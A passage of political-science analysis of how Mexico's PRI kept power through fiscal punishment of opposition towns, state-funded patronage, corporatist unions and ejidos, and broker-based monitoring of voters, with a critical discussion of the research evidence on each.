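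Better evidence of timing comes from after the PRI lost power. Simpser, Duquette-Rury and colleagues, in *Political Economy of Social Spending by Local Government*, studied a programme in which the three levels of government matched money that migrants sent home for public works. Between 2002 and 2007, municipalities timed their payments to the electoral calendar, although by then central governments in the region had put more of their social spending beyond politicians' control.

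### Why a working threat is hard to measure

The PRI's threat to cut funds left almost no evidence when it worked best. A town that feared a cut voted for the PRI and kept its funds, so its budget looked the same as that of a town that supported the party willingly. In the early 1980s, the government had only about 70 opposition towns in the whole country to punish. Finding few cuts in those years could therefore mean either that the threat was empty or that it was so effective the government rarely had to carry it out.

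By 1997 there were many more opposition towns, but only because the threat of punishment was failing. That July the PRI lost its majority in the Chamber of Deputies, and with it sole control of the federal budget. A party in that position may punish less than before because it has less money and power, or more because it is desperate. The 1997 gap is therefore weak evidence of what a town would have lost by voting against the PRI in 1965.

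The towns that left the PRI were also not a random sample. Those that could best afford to lose federal money had the least reason to stay, so their cuts may have been milder than a poor town would have faced, which would make the measured gap too small. But towns that the PRI had always neglected also had little to lose, and might have turned to the opposition because of the neglect. Their low funding would then look like punishment when it had caused the defection, and the measured gap would be too large.

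Comparing a town's funds before and after a different party took over would help to separate these cases. So would comparing towns the opposition barely won with towns it barely lost, since a margin of a few dozen votes is unlikely to reflect a deep difference in wealth or past treatment. The 1997 averages don't include either comparison. They are good evidence that a town's funding was linked to its governing party, and the reversal under PAN governors makes politics the most likely reason, but they don't show how much a given town lost because of its vote.

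Changes in how the government distributed money offer another test. In the late 1990s, it began to fund local public works by a formula based on poverty. It also started Progresa, which paid cash to poor mothers who kept their children in school and took them to clinics. Officials chose the families by measures of need. If officials' discretion had made favouritism possible, these rules should have reduced it. Pérez Yarahuán finds that politics had only a limited influence on how much federal programmes gave to municipalities between 1999 and 2005, and that the differences between programmes may depend on their allocation rules. But the PRI also lost the presidency during that period, so we cannot attribute the limited influence to the rules alone.

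In 2009, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues interviewed beneficiaries of Progresa, by then called Oportunidades, in 48 poor villages in Oaxaca, a southern state that the PRI still governed. All of them thought their benefits were safe however they voted. A mother of five remembered a different system: "Before, you had to be with the PRI to get anything from the government." A memory from years later is weak evidence for the size of any cut, but it suggests that people knew about the threat and thought it applied to their own loyalty as well as their town's vote.

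## Where did the party's money come from, and did losing it end its rule?

Loyal towns received government spending, which passed through a budget even when politics decided where it went. The PRI also needed money of its own for rallies, canvassers, advertising and gifts to voters. Greene argues that the party took this money from the state too, and that it lost power once the state had much less for it to take. In the University of Texas at Austin's *With close look at Mexico, government professor explains why powerful parties lose* (2007), he says dominant parties lose because they "run out of chicken". The cover of his book shows a man lifting a chicken off a grill next to a PRI election poster.

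### Five sources

Greene lists five kinds of public resource that dominant parties use illicitly:

- the budgets of state-owned enterprises, which political appointees run and whose dealings with the treasury are hard for outsiders to trace;
- secret lines in the public budget, some controlled by the executive and some reserved for the party's own legislators;
- public jobs, which go to supporters and not to opponents;
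- kickbacks and illegal donations from private firms that want the government to protect them from competition;
- the government's own offices, phones, postage, vehicles and staff, which the party uses for campaigning.

A party can take all this only if officials let it. In Mexico the government appointed and dismissed many officials as it liked, and public-sector unions tied to the PRI controlled the careers of others. No government seriously tried to create a professional civil service until 2001, after the party had left office.

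The PRI's opponents had almost no money. Until the 1990s they employed a handful of paid staff, and their candidates mostly paid for their own campaigns. A Mexican firm that relied on import permits or government contracts could lose them if officials learned that it had funded the opposition. This made it risky for such firms to do what big donors in the United States often do, which is to give something to the party they like less in case it wins. Greene (2007), in *Conclusions and Implications*, compares the PRI's means of reaching voters to a megaphone and its opponents' to a whisper.

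### Pemexgate

Parties seldom keep records of money they take illegally, so most evidence of these transfers is indirect. One transfer did leave records, which came to light after the PRI lost the presidency. In January 2002, *Indagan si equipo de Labastida desvió fondos de Pemex* (Castillo and Méndez, 2002) reported that federal prosecutors were holding three people who had worked on the 2000 campaign of Francisco Labastida, the PRI's presidential candidate. The prosecutors suspected that a billion pesos had gone from Pemex, the state oil company, to the PRI's campaigns through the oil workers' union.

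Receipts show part of how the money moved. According to a case file at INE, Mexico's electoral institute, the union's treasurer signed a letter on 8 June 2000, less than a month before the election, naming people who could collect cash for the union. They collected it through the bank Banorte, and the treasurer withdrew another 140 million pesos himself.

The institute found that the PRI had taken an undeclared 500 million pesos, about 50 million dollars at the time, from the union. In 2003 it fined the party about a billion pesos, a penalty that *La justicia electoral*, a book from Mexico's electoral tribunal, calls historic. The PRI's appeals lasted until July 2005 (INE, 2015). Prosecutors alleged that the union's money came from Pemex (Case, 2003, *Pemex oil profits were used in bid to grease political skids*), but the criminal cases against the company's former director and the union's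 leaders produced no convictions.

By 2000 the government had privatised much of what it once owned, but it had kept Pemex. If the prosecutors were right, Pemex and its union could still supply 50 million dollars for a single campaign, which is some evidence against the view that the party had run out of money. The PRI lost that election anyway. In Greene's account, however, the party's wealth had most of its effect long before any particular campaign, by influencing who was willing to join the opposition.

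### Who joins a party that expects to lose

If politicians wanted only to hold office, they would all join the dominant party, and it would have no opponents. Greene concludes that people who join the opposition must also value something else, which he takes to be the chance to express their beliefs. He distinguishes between office-seekers, who want to hold office and use it to promote their views, and message-seekers, who care more about changing minds than about winning.

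For an office-seeker, joining a party is worth

p × (o + e) − c

where p is the party's chance of winning, o is the value of office (allowing for the difficulty of getting nominated), e is the value of expressing a view through that party, and c is the cost of joining. For someone who joined the opposition, the cost included the favours and contacts that PRI members enjoyed, and in Mexico also the risk of losing a job, going to jail or being beaten. The value of e falls with the square of the distance between the person's views and the party's, so small disagreements matter little and large ones matter a great deal.

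This example uses invented numbers. The PRI is at 0 on a policy scale and an opposition party is at 10, and e is 100 minus the squared distance between a person and a party. Office is worth 20. Joining the opposition carries a penalty of 5, and joining the PRI carries none. A critic stands at 7 and a militant at 10.

| | Worth of joining the PRI | Worth of joining the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, opposition has a 20% chance | 57 | 17 |
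| Militant, opposition has a 20% chance | 16 | 19 |
| Critic, opposition has a 45% chance | 39 | 45 |
| Militant, opposition has a 45% chance | 11 | 49 |

When the opposition has a 20 percent chance of winning, the critic joins the PRI even though she agrees more with its opponents, and only the militant joins the opposition. At 45 percent, both join the opposition. Greene assumes that an opposition party's position is the average of its members' views, so a party of militants stays at 10 while most voters are near 0. It loses, its chances remain poor, and the next critic makes the same calculation. The PRI's money helps to sustain this cycle, because outspending its opponents everywhere lowers their chances whatever policies they offer.

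Harassment also deters critics from joining the opposition, but a ruling party can overdo it. If the penalty for joining rises from 5 to 10, even the militant does better in the PRI, by 16 to 14, and the opposition party disappears. In Greene's own calculations, at the highest penalty he tried, no office-seeker would join the opposition until its chance of winning reached about 48 percent. People shut out of opposition politics might turn to protest or armed revolt, so the PRI had a reason to keep it bearable.

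For message-seekers the formula is (p + a) × e − c, where a is the weight they give to expressing their views for its own sake. They may join a party that has no chance of winning, and it takes less disagreement with the PRI to move them to the opposition than it takes to move office-seekers. If a is 0.5 and the opposition has a 20 percent chance of winning, a message-seeker at 8 on the scale joins the opposition, while an office-seeker at the same point joins the PRI.

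The same process divided the PRI's opponents. The PAN attracted people well to the right of the average voter on economic policy, and the parties that preceded the PRD attracted people well to the left. Both sides wanted democracy, but they disagreed so much about the economy that some of them might have preferred a centrist PRI to a victory by the other side. This helps explain why the anti-PRI vote stayed divided.

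In this version of the model, Greene chooses a value for the opposition's chance of winning and works out who would join. He does not calculate how voters would then respond to the party those people create. A separate model in his book does. The vicious circle is therefore an interpretation of this model's results, though a plausible one.

### The 1999 survey

If Greene is right, people who joined the opposition when the PRI was richest and most repressive should hold the most extreme views. To test this, he and a team of interviewers surveyed leaders and activists of the three main parties between March and November 1999 and collected 1,470 responses. He matched each opposition member to conditions in the year they joined. He measured the PRI's resources by the size of state-owned enterprises relative to the economy, and repression by the civil liberties scores of Freedom House, an American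 organisation that rates countries' political freedom. He raised the scores for 1972 to 1976 by 10 percent because the full extent of official torture and disappearances in those years became known only after the PRI lost power.

Among office-seekers, economic views differed as Greene predicted. He scored those views from questions about capital flows, welfare and public ownership. For each extra percentage point of GDP that came from state enterprises in the year they joined, PAN office-seekers stood 0.020 further to the right and PRD office-seekers 0.013 further to the left. State enterprises shrank by almost 17 points of GDP between 1983 and 2000, which corresponds to a move towards the centre of about 0.34 for the PAN and 0.22 for the PRD. Researchers usually scale such scores so that one unit is a standard deviation; if Greene did, both shifts are modest.

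More repression was also associated with more extreme economic views among office-seekers (coefficients of 0.225 for the PAN and −0.229 for the PRD). Neither resources nor repression had a clear effect on message-seekers' economic views. Greene had expected only small effects for them because they care less about winning, and small effects are hard to detect.

New opposition members also became more likely to be office-seekers. Office-seekers made up about half of those who joined the PAN in the 1970s and nearly 60 percent in the 1990s. On the left, their share of new members rose from about 55 percent to nearly 70 percent.

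Greene's models explain only 10 to 12 percent of the variation in activists' views, so other factors explain most of why some were more radical than others. This matters little for a theory about averages. A bigger problem is that he surveyed everyone only once, in 1999. Members who joined in the 1970s might have been moderates then, or the moderates among them might have left. Greene replies that people who left the opposition for the PRI in the 1970s were no more moderate than those who stayed. He also argues that if experience had changed everyone's views in the same way, the differences between older and newer members would have faded, so it is more striking that he still found them.

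But the survey had not asked PRD members when they first joined the left, and the PRD itself dated only from 1989, so he estimated the year from the organisations they had belonged to before. His hundreds of respondents had also joined in only about thirty different years. State enterprises shrank steadily for much of that period, so anything else that changed steadily could produce the same pattern. The end of the Cold War, for example, probably made many people on the left friendlier to markets, whatever was happening to the PRI's finances.

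### Why the party lost when it did

The investment and production of state enterprises came to about 17 percent of GDP in the 1970s, peaked at 22.3 percent in 1983 and fell to 5.5 percent in 2000. With fewer state companies, the government had fewer jobs to hand out and less to offer private firms in return for donations. Greene expects this loss to have weakened the PRI gradually from the mid-1980s, as new opposition members became more moderate and their parties more attractive to ordinary voters.

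Hard times alone were not enough to remove the PRI, which survived for 15 years or more after the debt crisis of 1982. Greene points out that the state's economic role kept growing until 1984, so the party still had plenty to give away. In 1982 the government also nationalised the banks, which drove angry business owners into the PAN. They wanted much freer markets than the average voter did, and the opposition became more extreme just as more voters were looking for an alternative.

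The PRI lost the presidency in 2000 in fairly good economic times, so a crisis doesn't explain that defeat either. Weingast reports that the economy grew by an average of 5.1 percent a year from 1996 to 1999. *Why Dominant Parties Lose* notes that the right-wing PAN won, even though the left-wing PRD might have been expected to benefit, because free-market policies were partly responsible for the austerity that had turned voters against the PRI.

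Other countries give Greene's argument some support. Malaysia's ruling party, UMNO, kept power through the Asian financial crisis of 1997 after refusing the cuts that the International Monetary Fund recommended and keeping the state at the centre of the economy. It did not lose a national election until 2018. Italy's Christian Democrats lost their dominance in 1992, after privatisation and the loss of more than 150,000 public jobs. In *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance*, Greene (2010) compares election results across countries and over time, and finds that dominant parties survive poor economic performance but fail when privatisation cuts off their access to state money.

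This explanation fits the years in between poorly. The PRI had its worst scare in 1988, before privatisation had gone far, then recovered in 1991 and won again in 1994 while the state was still selling companies. PRONASOL may be the reason, since it gave the party new patronage funded from the ordinary budget. If so, money still mattered, but the size of state enterprises is a poor measure of how much the party had.

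Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast put more weight on trade. Weingast writes that before 1985 nearly 80 percent of Mexico's exports came from the state oil company, while manufacturers sold at home and depended on the government for permits, cheap credit and protection from imports. Once the government opened the economy, firms and towns could earn a living from trade with the United States instead. If this explanation is right, the PRI should have begun losing local elections after the mid-1980s, first in places with strong foreign links. Baja California, the border state that the PRI lost in 1989, fits this prediction well, as does the pattern of opposition towns in 1995.

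Ciudad Juárez fits less well, because it elected the PAN in 1983, before trade opened. It may already have had enough business with El Paso, just across the border, to manage without the PRI's money. Its finances show that a town could replace what it lost from the PRI, but not that trade reform led it to leave the party. The 300 percent rise in the city's own revenue in 1984 may also overstate the gain. If the figure ignores inflation, which was above 50 percent a year, that revenue could buy at most about two and a half times as much as before, still a large increase.

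If new election rules ended the PRI's rule, its decline should have come later and more suddenly than if the loss of money did. The reform of 1996 made the electoral authority independent of the government and gave opposition parties far more public money, and the PRI lost its majority in the lower house the next year. Campaign spending also fits this explanation. In 1994, after a decade of privatisation, the PRI still accounted for 72 percent of all campaign spending, but by 2000 its share had fallen to 38 percent. These figures leave out hidden money such as the oil union's, and other parties had hidden money too. According to vLex's *Instituto Federal Electoral (IFE)*, the institute fined the PAN and the Green party almost 49 million dollars for taking foreign money for Fox's campaign.

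The rules cannot explain why the PRI had already lost the governorship and the towns by 1995. They also don't explain why a ruling party would agree to fund its opponents. Greene thinks the PRI, short of patronage money, turned first to private donors and then to public funding, which it had to share with them. *Electoral Reform in Mexico's Hegemonic Party System* emphasises legitimacy instead. It argues that after fifteen years of economic trouble, the party could keep control only through fraud and enormous campaign spending, both of which discredited the elections it won.

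The debt crisis led to most of these changes. Mexican industry had relied on imported machinery, which the country paid for with farm exports and later with oil and foreign loans. When the loans stopped, Weingast argues, the government had little choice but to open the economy, even though this weakened its control over towns and firms. Privatisation began in the same years. The PRI kept power in 1982, but the crisis forced it to give up much of what had let it survive earlier discontent.

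The dates suggest that trade helped the opposition win its first local strongholds and that shrinking patronage weakened the party more slowly. They cannot show why the PRI lost its majority in 1997, because the peso crisis and the electoral reform had both happened in the previous three years.

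## How were workers, peasants and the middle class tied to the party?

Cutting a town's funds hurt the PRI's supporters there as much as its opponents. The party could target individuals more precisely through the organisations they belonged to as workers, farmers or civil servants. A union boss or peasant leader could get one man fired or denied a loan without harming his neighbours. Political scientists call this arrangement corporatism, in which the ruling party or the state organises citizens by occupation into bodies that it recognises and controls.

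### The sectors

When Cárdenas refounded the party in 1938, he gave it four sectors: labour, peasants, the army, and a "popular" sector of mainly teachers and civil servants. He told critics who objected to soldiers in a party that the army was already in politics and that he had reduced its voice to one in four. His successor, Ávila Camacho, dissolved the military sector, but the other three lasted.

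The sectors pushed aside the regional strongmen who had joined the party in 1929. LASA Forum's *Revolution and Democratic Pluralism in Mexico* describes the change as centralising the exchange of loyalty for rewards. The strongmen had bargained for their own followers, but the heads of the new national organisations owed their positions largely to the president.

The labour sector's main body was the Confederation of Mexican Workers (CTM), which the Marxist Vicente Lombardo Toledano founded in 1936. Fidel Velázquez took it over in 1941 and was able to lead it until he died in 1997 because the ban on re-election did not apply to unions. Members could expect wage rises in good years, some job security and help finding work, and their leaders could expect seats in Congress. In return, the confederation kept wage demands and strikes within limits the president would accept, and brought its members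 out to vote.

Peasants sought land and credit through the National Peasant Confederation (CNC). The party kept peasants and workers in separate organisations because a combined one might have been strong enough to bargain with the president as an equal.

The popular sector took its lasting form in 1943 as the National Confederation of Popular Organisations (CNOP). It brought together professionals, small traders and the unions of government employees, including the teachers' union, which also came to mobilise voters. Civil servants gained secure jobs and, later, their own health and housing schemes, but gave up most of their right to strike. Market traders needed permits for their stalls, and an organisation with contacts in the town hall could get them.

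Large groups belonged to none of the party's sectors. According to LASA Forum, landless peasants, the unemployed and people working without a contract paid for the benefits that went to the party's supporters. Business owners also stayed outside the party, but Ávila Camacho gave their associations the right to be consulted.

### How officials chose a union's leaders

The constitution of 1917 gave workers the right to organise and to strike, but the labour law of 1931 let officials decide who could use those rights. A union had to register with the authorities, and its newly elected leaders needed an official certificate, the *toma de nota*, before they could sign a contract or draw on the union's bank account. An official who disliked the result of a union election could withhold the certificate from the winners and give it to their rivals.

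Strikers faced a similar obstacle, because boards of government, employer and union representatives decided whether a strike met the law's requirements. If a board declared it "non-existent", the strikers had 24 hours to go back to work or lose their jobs.

Many collective contracts contained an exclusion clause, which obliged the employer to dismiss anyone the union expelled. A worker who campaigned against his union's leaders could therefore lose his job even if his employer had no complaint about him. The Supreme Court ruled against the clause only in 2001, after the PRI had lost the presidency.

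### The railway workers

In the 1940s most of Mexico's freight moved by rail, and the railway union had 90,000 members. Cárdenas had put the union in charge of the railways in 1938. After a run of strikes and wrecks, Ávila Camacho took back control and let managers hire and fire as they liked, according to Time's *Latin America Unions Out*.

The union then turned against the CTM. Domínguez Nava's *1948. Represión a la rebelión ferrocarrilera* describes how two of the union's leaders, Luis Gómez Zepeda and Valentín Campa, decided in 1947 that they could not win the confederation's leadership. They left with the telephone and electricity workers and helped found a rival, which claimed 400,000 members. The miners and the oil workers also opposed President Alemán's labour policy. He was trying to industrialise the country quickly, and unions he did not control could stop its trains, mines and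 fuel supply.

Some railway workers had complaints of their own about Gómez Zepeda and Campa. A committee for "cleansing" the union accused the two men of staying in office a year too long and of charging members extra dues. Most railway workers liked the idea of a clean-up, although four Mexico City branches thought it was a trick. Campa later wrote that the president's office was paying a group of railwaymen to tour the country on government passes and work against the leadership. Campa was not a neutral witness, but Velázquez did side with the committee in a message to the president.

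In October 1948 the government settled the dispute by force. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2025) recounts how the government jailed union leaders for misusing funds, although the members had authorised the spending. Jesús Díaz de León, the government's choice to run the union, then descended on its Mexico City headquarters with about 600 men. Official recognition made his position legal regardless of how he had gained it. Díaz de León liked to dress as a *charro*, a Mexican horseman, and Mexicans have called government-backed union bosses *charros* ever since.

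The new leaders helped hold down wages so that the railways could carry freight cheaply. In effect, railway workers subsidized industry. By 1958 the workers wanted a raise and leaders they had chosen themselves. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College, the railways' general manager asked that May for 60 days to study the wage claim. The delay would have pushed the dispute past the presidential election on 6 July.

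Demetrio Vallejo, a veteran organiser and former communist, helped form a strike committee in the southern state of Oaxaca, and telegraph operators passed its messages across the country. On 26 June the committee began calling stoppages of about two hours, which it lengthened over the next few days. The government agreed to hold union elections, and Vallejo won.

Vallejo called new strikes early in 1959, just after López Mateos became president. This time the labour board declared the strikes non-existent and the government used the army. Time reported that soldiers locked more than 1,000 railway workers in a military camp in one night and guarded the stations while the railways advertised for strikebreakers. Mexico's human rights commission, CNDH (2026), quotes the labour scholar Héctor Santos Azuela as saying that more than 10,000 workers lost their jobs. If the union was still as large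 as in 1948, that was more than one member in nine. He spent eleven years in prison.

In both cases, the legal powers had to be backed by force. Díaz de León needed his 600 men as well as his certificate, and the 1959 strikes continued after the ruling against them until soldiers came. Most unions never pushed the government that far, either because their members were content or because they had heard what happened to the railwaymen.

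### Land that could not be sold

Peasants had fought for land in the revolution, and between 1914 and 1992 Mexico's governments distributed 103 million hectares, just over half the country, to 3.5 million families (de Janvry, Gonzalez-Navarro and Sadoulet 2014, *Are land reforms granting complete property rights politically risky?*). The land went to about 32,000 communities called ejidos. Each member received a plot to farm, a place to build a house and a share in the common pasture and forest.

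The member did not own his plot, however, and could not sell it, rent it out or mortgage it. The rules also forbade him to hire labour, leave the land idle for two years or divide it among his children, since only one could inherit. Many farmers must have broken these rules, if only by paying a neighbour to help with the harvest, and anyone who did gave the authorities a reason to take his plot.

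The rules also made the farmer dependent on the state in less obvious ways. Because he could not mortgage his land, he had little to offer an ordinary bank and had to borrow from a government one. State companies sold him seed and fertiliser, insured his crop and bought what he had to sell. In irrigated areas the government also controlled the water. The CNC managed these dealings, and the local bosses who ran the ejidos were supposed to deliver their community's votes to the PRI as a block in return for public money.

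The government gave peasants land without full title, so they continued to depend on favours that it could stop. A farmer who had received his plot in 1937, for example, still needed a loan before every planting season. With full title, peasants could have taken the land and voted as they pleased, just as a town could after the PRI had paved its road.

### What the land bought, and what it cost

Albertus, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues (2016), in *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps*, tested whether this arrangement helped the party. They compared the amount of land distributed in each Mexican state from 1917 to 1992 with the state's elections, unrest and economic growth. Governments distributed more land in election years and where a rural revolt seemed more likely. The PRI's vote also declined more slowly in states that had received more land.

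President Luis Echeverría's record fits the link between land reform and unrest. Experience Rich Anthropology's *Historical Notes on Mexico's Land Reform* recounts that he declared land reform dead when he took office in 1970, but reversed his position two years later, when basic foods were scarce and peasants were mobilising.

The slower decline in the PRI's vote is harder to interpret because the states that received a lot of land may have been poor and rural, and the party might have lasted longer there anyway. The researchers also used instrumental variables, a method that looks only at the part of land distribution explained by some outside factor, and found the same results. The method works only if the outside factor affected votes solely through land, which nobody can prove from the data. Like the early research on PRONASOL, the study also has only state totals.

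The researchers found that distributing land this way greatly reduced long-term growth. Farmers who could not borrow against their land or add to it had trouble investing, and efficient farmers could not buy out the others. In an early version of the study, land distributed in the previous five years was associated with faster growth, perhaps because farmers were putting idle fields to use, while the total distributed over decades was associated with slower growth. A president with six years in office would have enjoyed the early gains and left the slower growth to his successors.

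Slow growth may even have helped the party, since *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* also reports that growth and modernisation eroded the PRI's support over the long run. That would have given the party less reason to fix the ejido, though it does not mean that any president set out to keep the countryside poor.

### When farmers received titles

In 1992 the PRI changed the constitution to end land distribution and let ejido members gain firmer rights to their plots. Over the next 14 years, officials mapped the plots and issued certificates in 92 percent of ejidos. Farmers with certificates could hire workers, rent out their land or sell it to other members, and an ejido could vote to turn its plots into private property.

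Certificates reached different ejidos in different years, so de Janvry and colleagues could compare changes in voting between places that had them and places still waiting. Over six congressional elections, certification raised the PAN's vote share by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 percent, while the party that issued the certificates gained nothing. Castañeda Dower and Pfutze found that in municipal elections from 1990 to 2007, certification cut the PRI's chance of winning by up to 15 percent.

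Researchers disagree about why farmers who received land certificates became more likely to vote for the opposition. Castañeda Dower and Pfutze argue that insecure land rights had discouraged farmers from doing so, and that certificates removed this fear. De Janvry and colleagues think that farmers with property to protect came to prefer the party that favoured markets, and point out that the shift was larger where land was more valuable. But before certification, farmers with valuable land also had more to lose, so this pattern fits both explanations. A better test would be whether certificates also increased votes for the left-wing PRD, which had no special appeal to new property owners.

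A shift of 1.5 points is small for a change that removed one of the party's main threats. One likely reason is that the threat had already weakened. After the debt crisis, the government closed many of the banks and companies that served the ejidos, so farmers had fewer favours to lose by the time the certificates came. Another is that party leaders now had other priorities. A trade agreement with the United States and Canada was on the way, and the PRI's economists wanted farms that could compete with imports and cared less about controlling the rural vote.

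### Control or a bargain

Many Mexican scholars have seen the sectors mainly as a means of control. Domínguez Nava quotes the sociologist Sergio de la Peña, who held that the *charro* system let the state dominate labour and kept any single confederation from growing too powerful. He also quotes another sociologist, José Luis Reyna, who held that only the miners and the electricians kept any autonomy after the purges of the late 1940s, and that their autonomy posed no danger to the government.

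Others have put more weight on members' gains, which were substantial. Millions of families got land, and under Cárdenas organised workers got higher wages and protection for their rights. Labour could also defend its position. When Alemán's circle wanted to abolish the sectors in 1946, the CTM resisted and the sectors survived. But the CTM was defending its own share of power, which gave little protection in 1948 to the railway workers' union, which had left the CTM.

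The two views conflict less than they seem to. Threatening to take away a man's job or plot worked only because it was worth having, so real benefits strengthened the party's control. The views differ more over whether members would have chosen these leaders and contracts for themselves, which most members could not safely say for decades.

In 2019 Mexico passed a labour reform it had promised as part of a new trade agreement with the United States and Canada. The reform replaced the old labour boards with courts, required unions to elect their leaders by secret ballot, and ordered them to put every existing collective contract to a vote of the workers it covered. Many of these contracts were "protection contracts", which an employer signs with a friendly union to keep a more demanding one out, sometimes without the workers' knowledge.

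By the 2023 deadline, unions had put only a minority of the registered contracts to a vote, and the rest lapsed. Some of the lapsed contracts belonged to firms that had closed, so not all of them are evidence of sham unions. When workers did vote, they usually approved the contract, perhaps because rejecting it meant ending the only one they had. The best-known exception was the General Motors plant at Silao, in central Mexico, where workers voted down a CTM union's contract in 2021 and elected an independent union to replace the CTM union the following year.

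## How did the party check that people voted as they were told?

A union boss or ejido leader could punish a man for voting against the PRI only if he knew how the man had voted. The ballot was secret by law, so people could accept a gift or a loan and then vote for somebody else.

The party's leaders could not know which families in a distant village needed a bag of cement or a lift to the polls, so they relied on intermediaries, known as brokers, to hand out the party's benefits and bring out its voters. But a broker could pocket the money, stay at home on election day and blame the rain for a poor result, so the party also had to watch its brokers, who were easier to watch than voters.

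### What a local boss controlled

In the countryside the broker was often a cacique, a local boss who controlled access to land, work or officials. Magaloni quotes the political scientist Wayne Cornelius, who writes that pressure from caciques, peasant leaders and union leaders gave the PRI a shrinking but crucial bloc of votes in the poorest districts until the early 1990s. The rewards included small kitchen appliances, land titles and public jobs.

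The elected head of an ejido was well placed to become a cacique, because government programmes reached the members through him. In a complaint published in 2001, a farmer in the ejido Rafael Martínez de Escobar, in the southern state of Tabasco, said that the government had promised him relief after a flood but the head of the ejido had refused it. He said the head told him that, on the state government's instructions, only PRI supporters would get help. Horacio Larreguy, a political economist, cited the case in a talk at the Center for U.S.-Mexican Studies' *2013 USMEX Associates Conference*.

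If the farmer's account is right, the head decided who got relief but took orders from the state capital, which the PRI still controlled. He also owed the party votes, and the party's peasant confederation, the CNC, checked whether leaders like him delivered them. A newspaper estimated in 2000 that the CNC brought in more than 35 percent of the PRI's votes. The head may instead have refused the farmer for his own reasons and used the state government as an excuse.

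Voters did not always follow a broker out of fear. In *Political Clientelism in Mexico*, Hagene (2015) studied Cuajimalpa, a borough on the western edge of Mexico City. A politician named Adrián won it for the PRI in 2012, when the party lost the capital's other 15 boroughs. His brokers had split over whether to support him. Most voters seem to have followed their own broker, but Hagene found no threats or coercion.

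Voters had practical reasons to vote as they were told. According to *Deep Politics*, people in such communities still need connections to someone more powerful to get public services, and they value operators who can *jalar gente*, or pull people along. MIT GOV/LAB's *Off-Center Middlemen* describes poor and rural places where people often have to ask a party's broker for a cash transfer, a new roof or a stove. A woman who expects to need her broker next year may vote as he suggests even if he cannot check. In Cuajimalpa, though, brokers supported rival candidates, whereas few villagers in the 1960s had a second broker to turn to.

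### What a broker could see

*Parties, Brokers and Voter Mobilization* (Larreguy, Marshall and Querubín, 2015) collects many of the fullest descriptions of election-day methods, which come from recent elections. One of the most widespread methods was *acarreo*, or hauling, in which brokers hired buses and taxis to take people to the polls. A taxi driver could earn up to 2,000 pesos, about 150 dollars, a day. In *operación tamal*, the broker first gathered his voters for breakfast, which let him count them before they left. Hauling is illegal, and one newspaper reported that the PRI had put stickers of the rival PRD on its taxis. Alianza Cívica, an election-monitoring group, estimated that 14 percent of voters in 2012 came to the polls in this kind of transport.

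In some areas the party also gave brokers a form, printed with the PRI's logo, for listing the name, address, telephone number and voter card number of each voter they promised to bring. At the polling station, the party's representatives noted who had voted and compared the names with the broker's list, a method known as the "bingo system".

Finding out whom a person had voted for took more effort. A broker could give a voter a ballot he had already marked. She put it in the box and brought back her own blank ballot, which he marked for the next voter. In recent elections, brokers have also lent voters mobile phones to photograph their ballots, or sent children into the booth to look.

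| Method | What the broker or party learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Driving people to the polls | Who arrived | How they voted |
| Checking names against a list | Which promised voters took part | How they voted |
| Pre-marked ballot | That the voter probably cast it | Whether she would have voted that way anyway |
| Photograph of the ballot | How she marked it | Whether she changed it afterwards |
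| Open vote in a village assembly | Everyone's public choice | What they would choose in private |
| Count from one polling station | How several hundred people voted in total | Who cast which vote |

Evidence from Oaxaca is unclear on whether open voting helped the party control villages. In 1995 the state let municipalities elect their mayors by local custom, as many had done in practice for decades, and by 1997, 418 of the 570 had chosen to. Some of them use secret ballots, while others vote in public. Benton's *Latin America's (Legal) Subnational Authoritarian Enclaves* (2007) reports that the leading party won by larger margins in municipalities with customary rules than in those with ordinary party elections. But the particular customary rules, including whether people voted openly, had no consistent effect on those margins.

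Benton thinks political isolation matters more. Customary elections formally exclude parties, so a local leader's opponents find it harder to bring in allies from outside. That exclusion also means the margins she measured must come from other elections, where the ballot was secret. Her results therefore do not show that villagers felt free to speak up in an open assembly.

### Judging a broker by his results

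Larreguy and his co-authors set out the party's problem with brokers as a simple contract. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a day of rounding up voters costs a broker 500 pesos in petrol, time and favours. The party promises to pay him w pesos and withholds the money only if it finds out that he did nothing, which happens with probability p. If he works, he ends the day with w − 500. If he stays at home, he can expect (1 − p) × w. He therefore works only if

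w − 500 ≥ (1 − p) × w, which means w ≥ 500 / p.

A party that catches half of its idle brokers has to offer 1,000 pesos, but one that catches only a tenth has to offer 5,000. Parties that can check on their brokers should therefore buy more of this work.

Local election results are an easy way to check whether a broker delivered votes. Suppose that the PRI usually wins 300 votes in a neighbourhood and pays a broker to bring in 50 more. If the count comes to 290, he probably did very little. The party can judge him by the total without seeing anyone's ballot. The result for a whole city would be much less useful because it would mix the work of hundreds of brokers. Mexican politicians told other researchers in interviews that they judged their brokers by results from precincts or single polling stations.

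Larreguy and colleagues tested whether more detailed results led to more mobilisation. Mexican electoral precincts must have an additional polling station for every 750 registered voters, so a precinct with 749 voters has one station and one with 751 has two. Officials put the new station next to the old one and divide voters between them by surname, so nobody has to travel further. The researchers compared precincts just above and just below these thresholds in congressional elections from 2000 to 2012, using results from 27,697 polling stations.

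An additional polling station raised turnout by 0.85 percentage points, from an average of about 54 percent. The PRI gained 0.45 points and the PAN 0.41, both as shares of all registered voters. The PRD, which often campaigned against vote buying, gained almost nothing.

The researchers argue that a second count helps a party judge whether a broker was lazy or unlucky. His work should affect both polling stations equally, so if only one has a poor result, he is probably not to blame. This argument requires bad luck that can affect one station but not the other, such as a late opening. If the luck consisted only of individual voters' whims, the party could learn as much about the broker from the precinct's total as from two separate counts.

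Something other than monitoring could have raised turnout. A second station shortens the queue, and its staff may vote when they would otherwise have stayed at home. In a precinct with 750 voters, 0.85 points is only about six people, so a few extra officials could account for much of the increase. The researchers argue that these explanations do not fit the pattern of the PRI's gains, which were largest, at nearly 1.5 points, where the average voter lived about 1.75 kilometres from the polls, and smaller both nearer and further away. Their model predicts this pattern for a party with many rural supporters, because supporters who live far away are more likely to stay at home without a lift, but beyond some distance it costs too much to fetch them. The pattern makes the monitoring explanation more convincing, but few voters lived that far out, and the average distance was only 200 metres.

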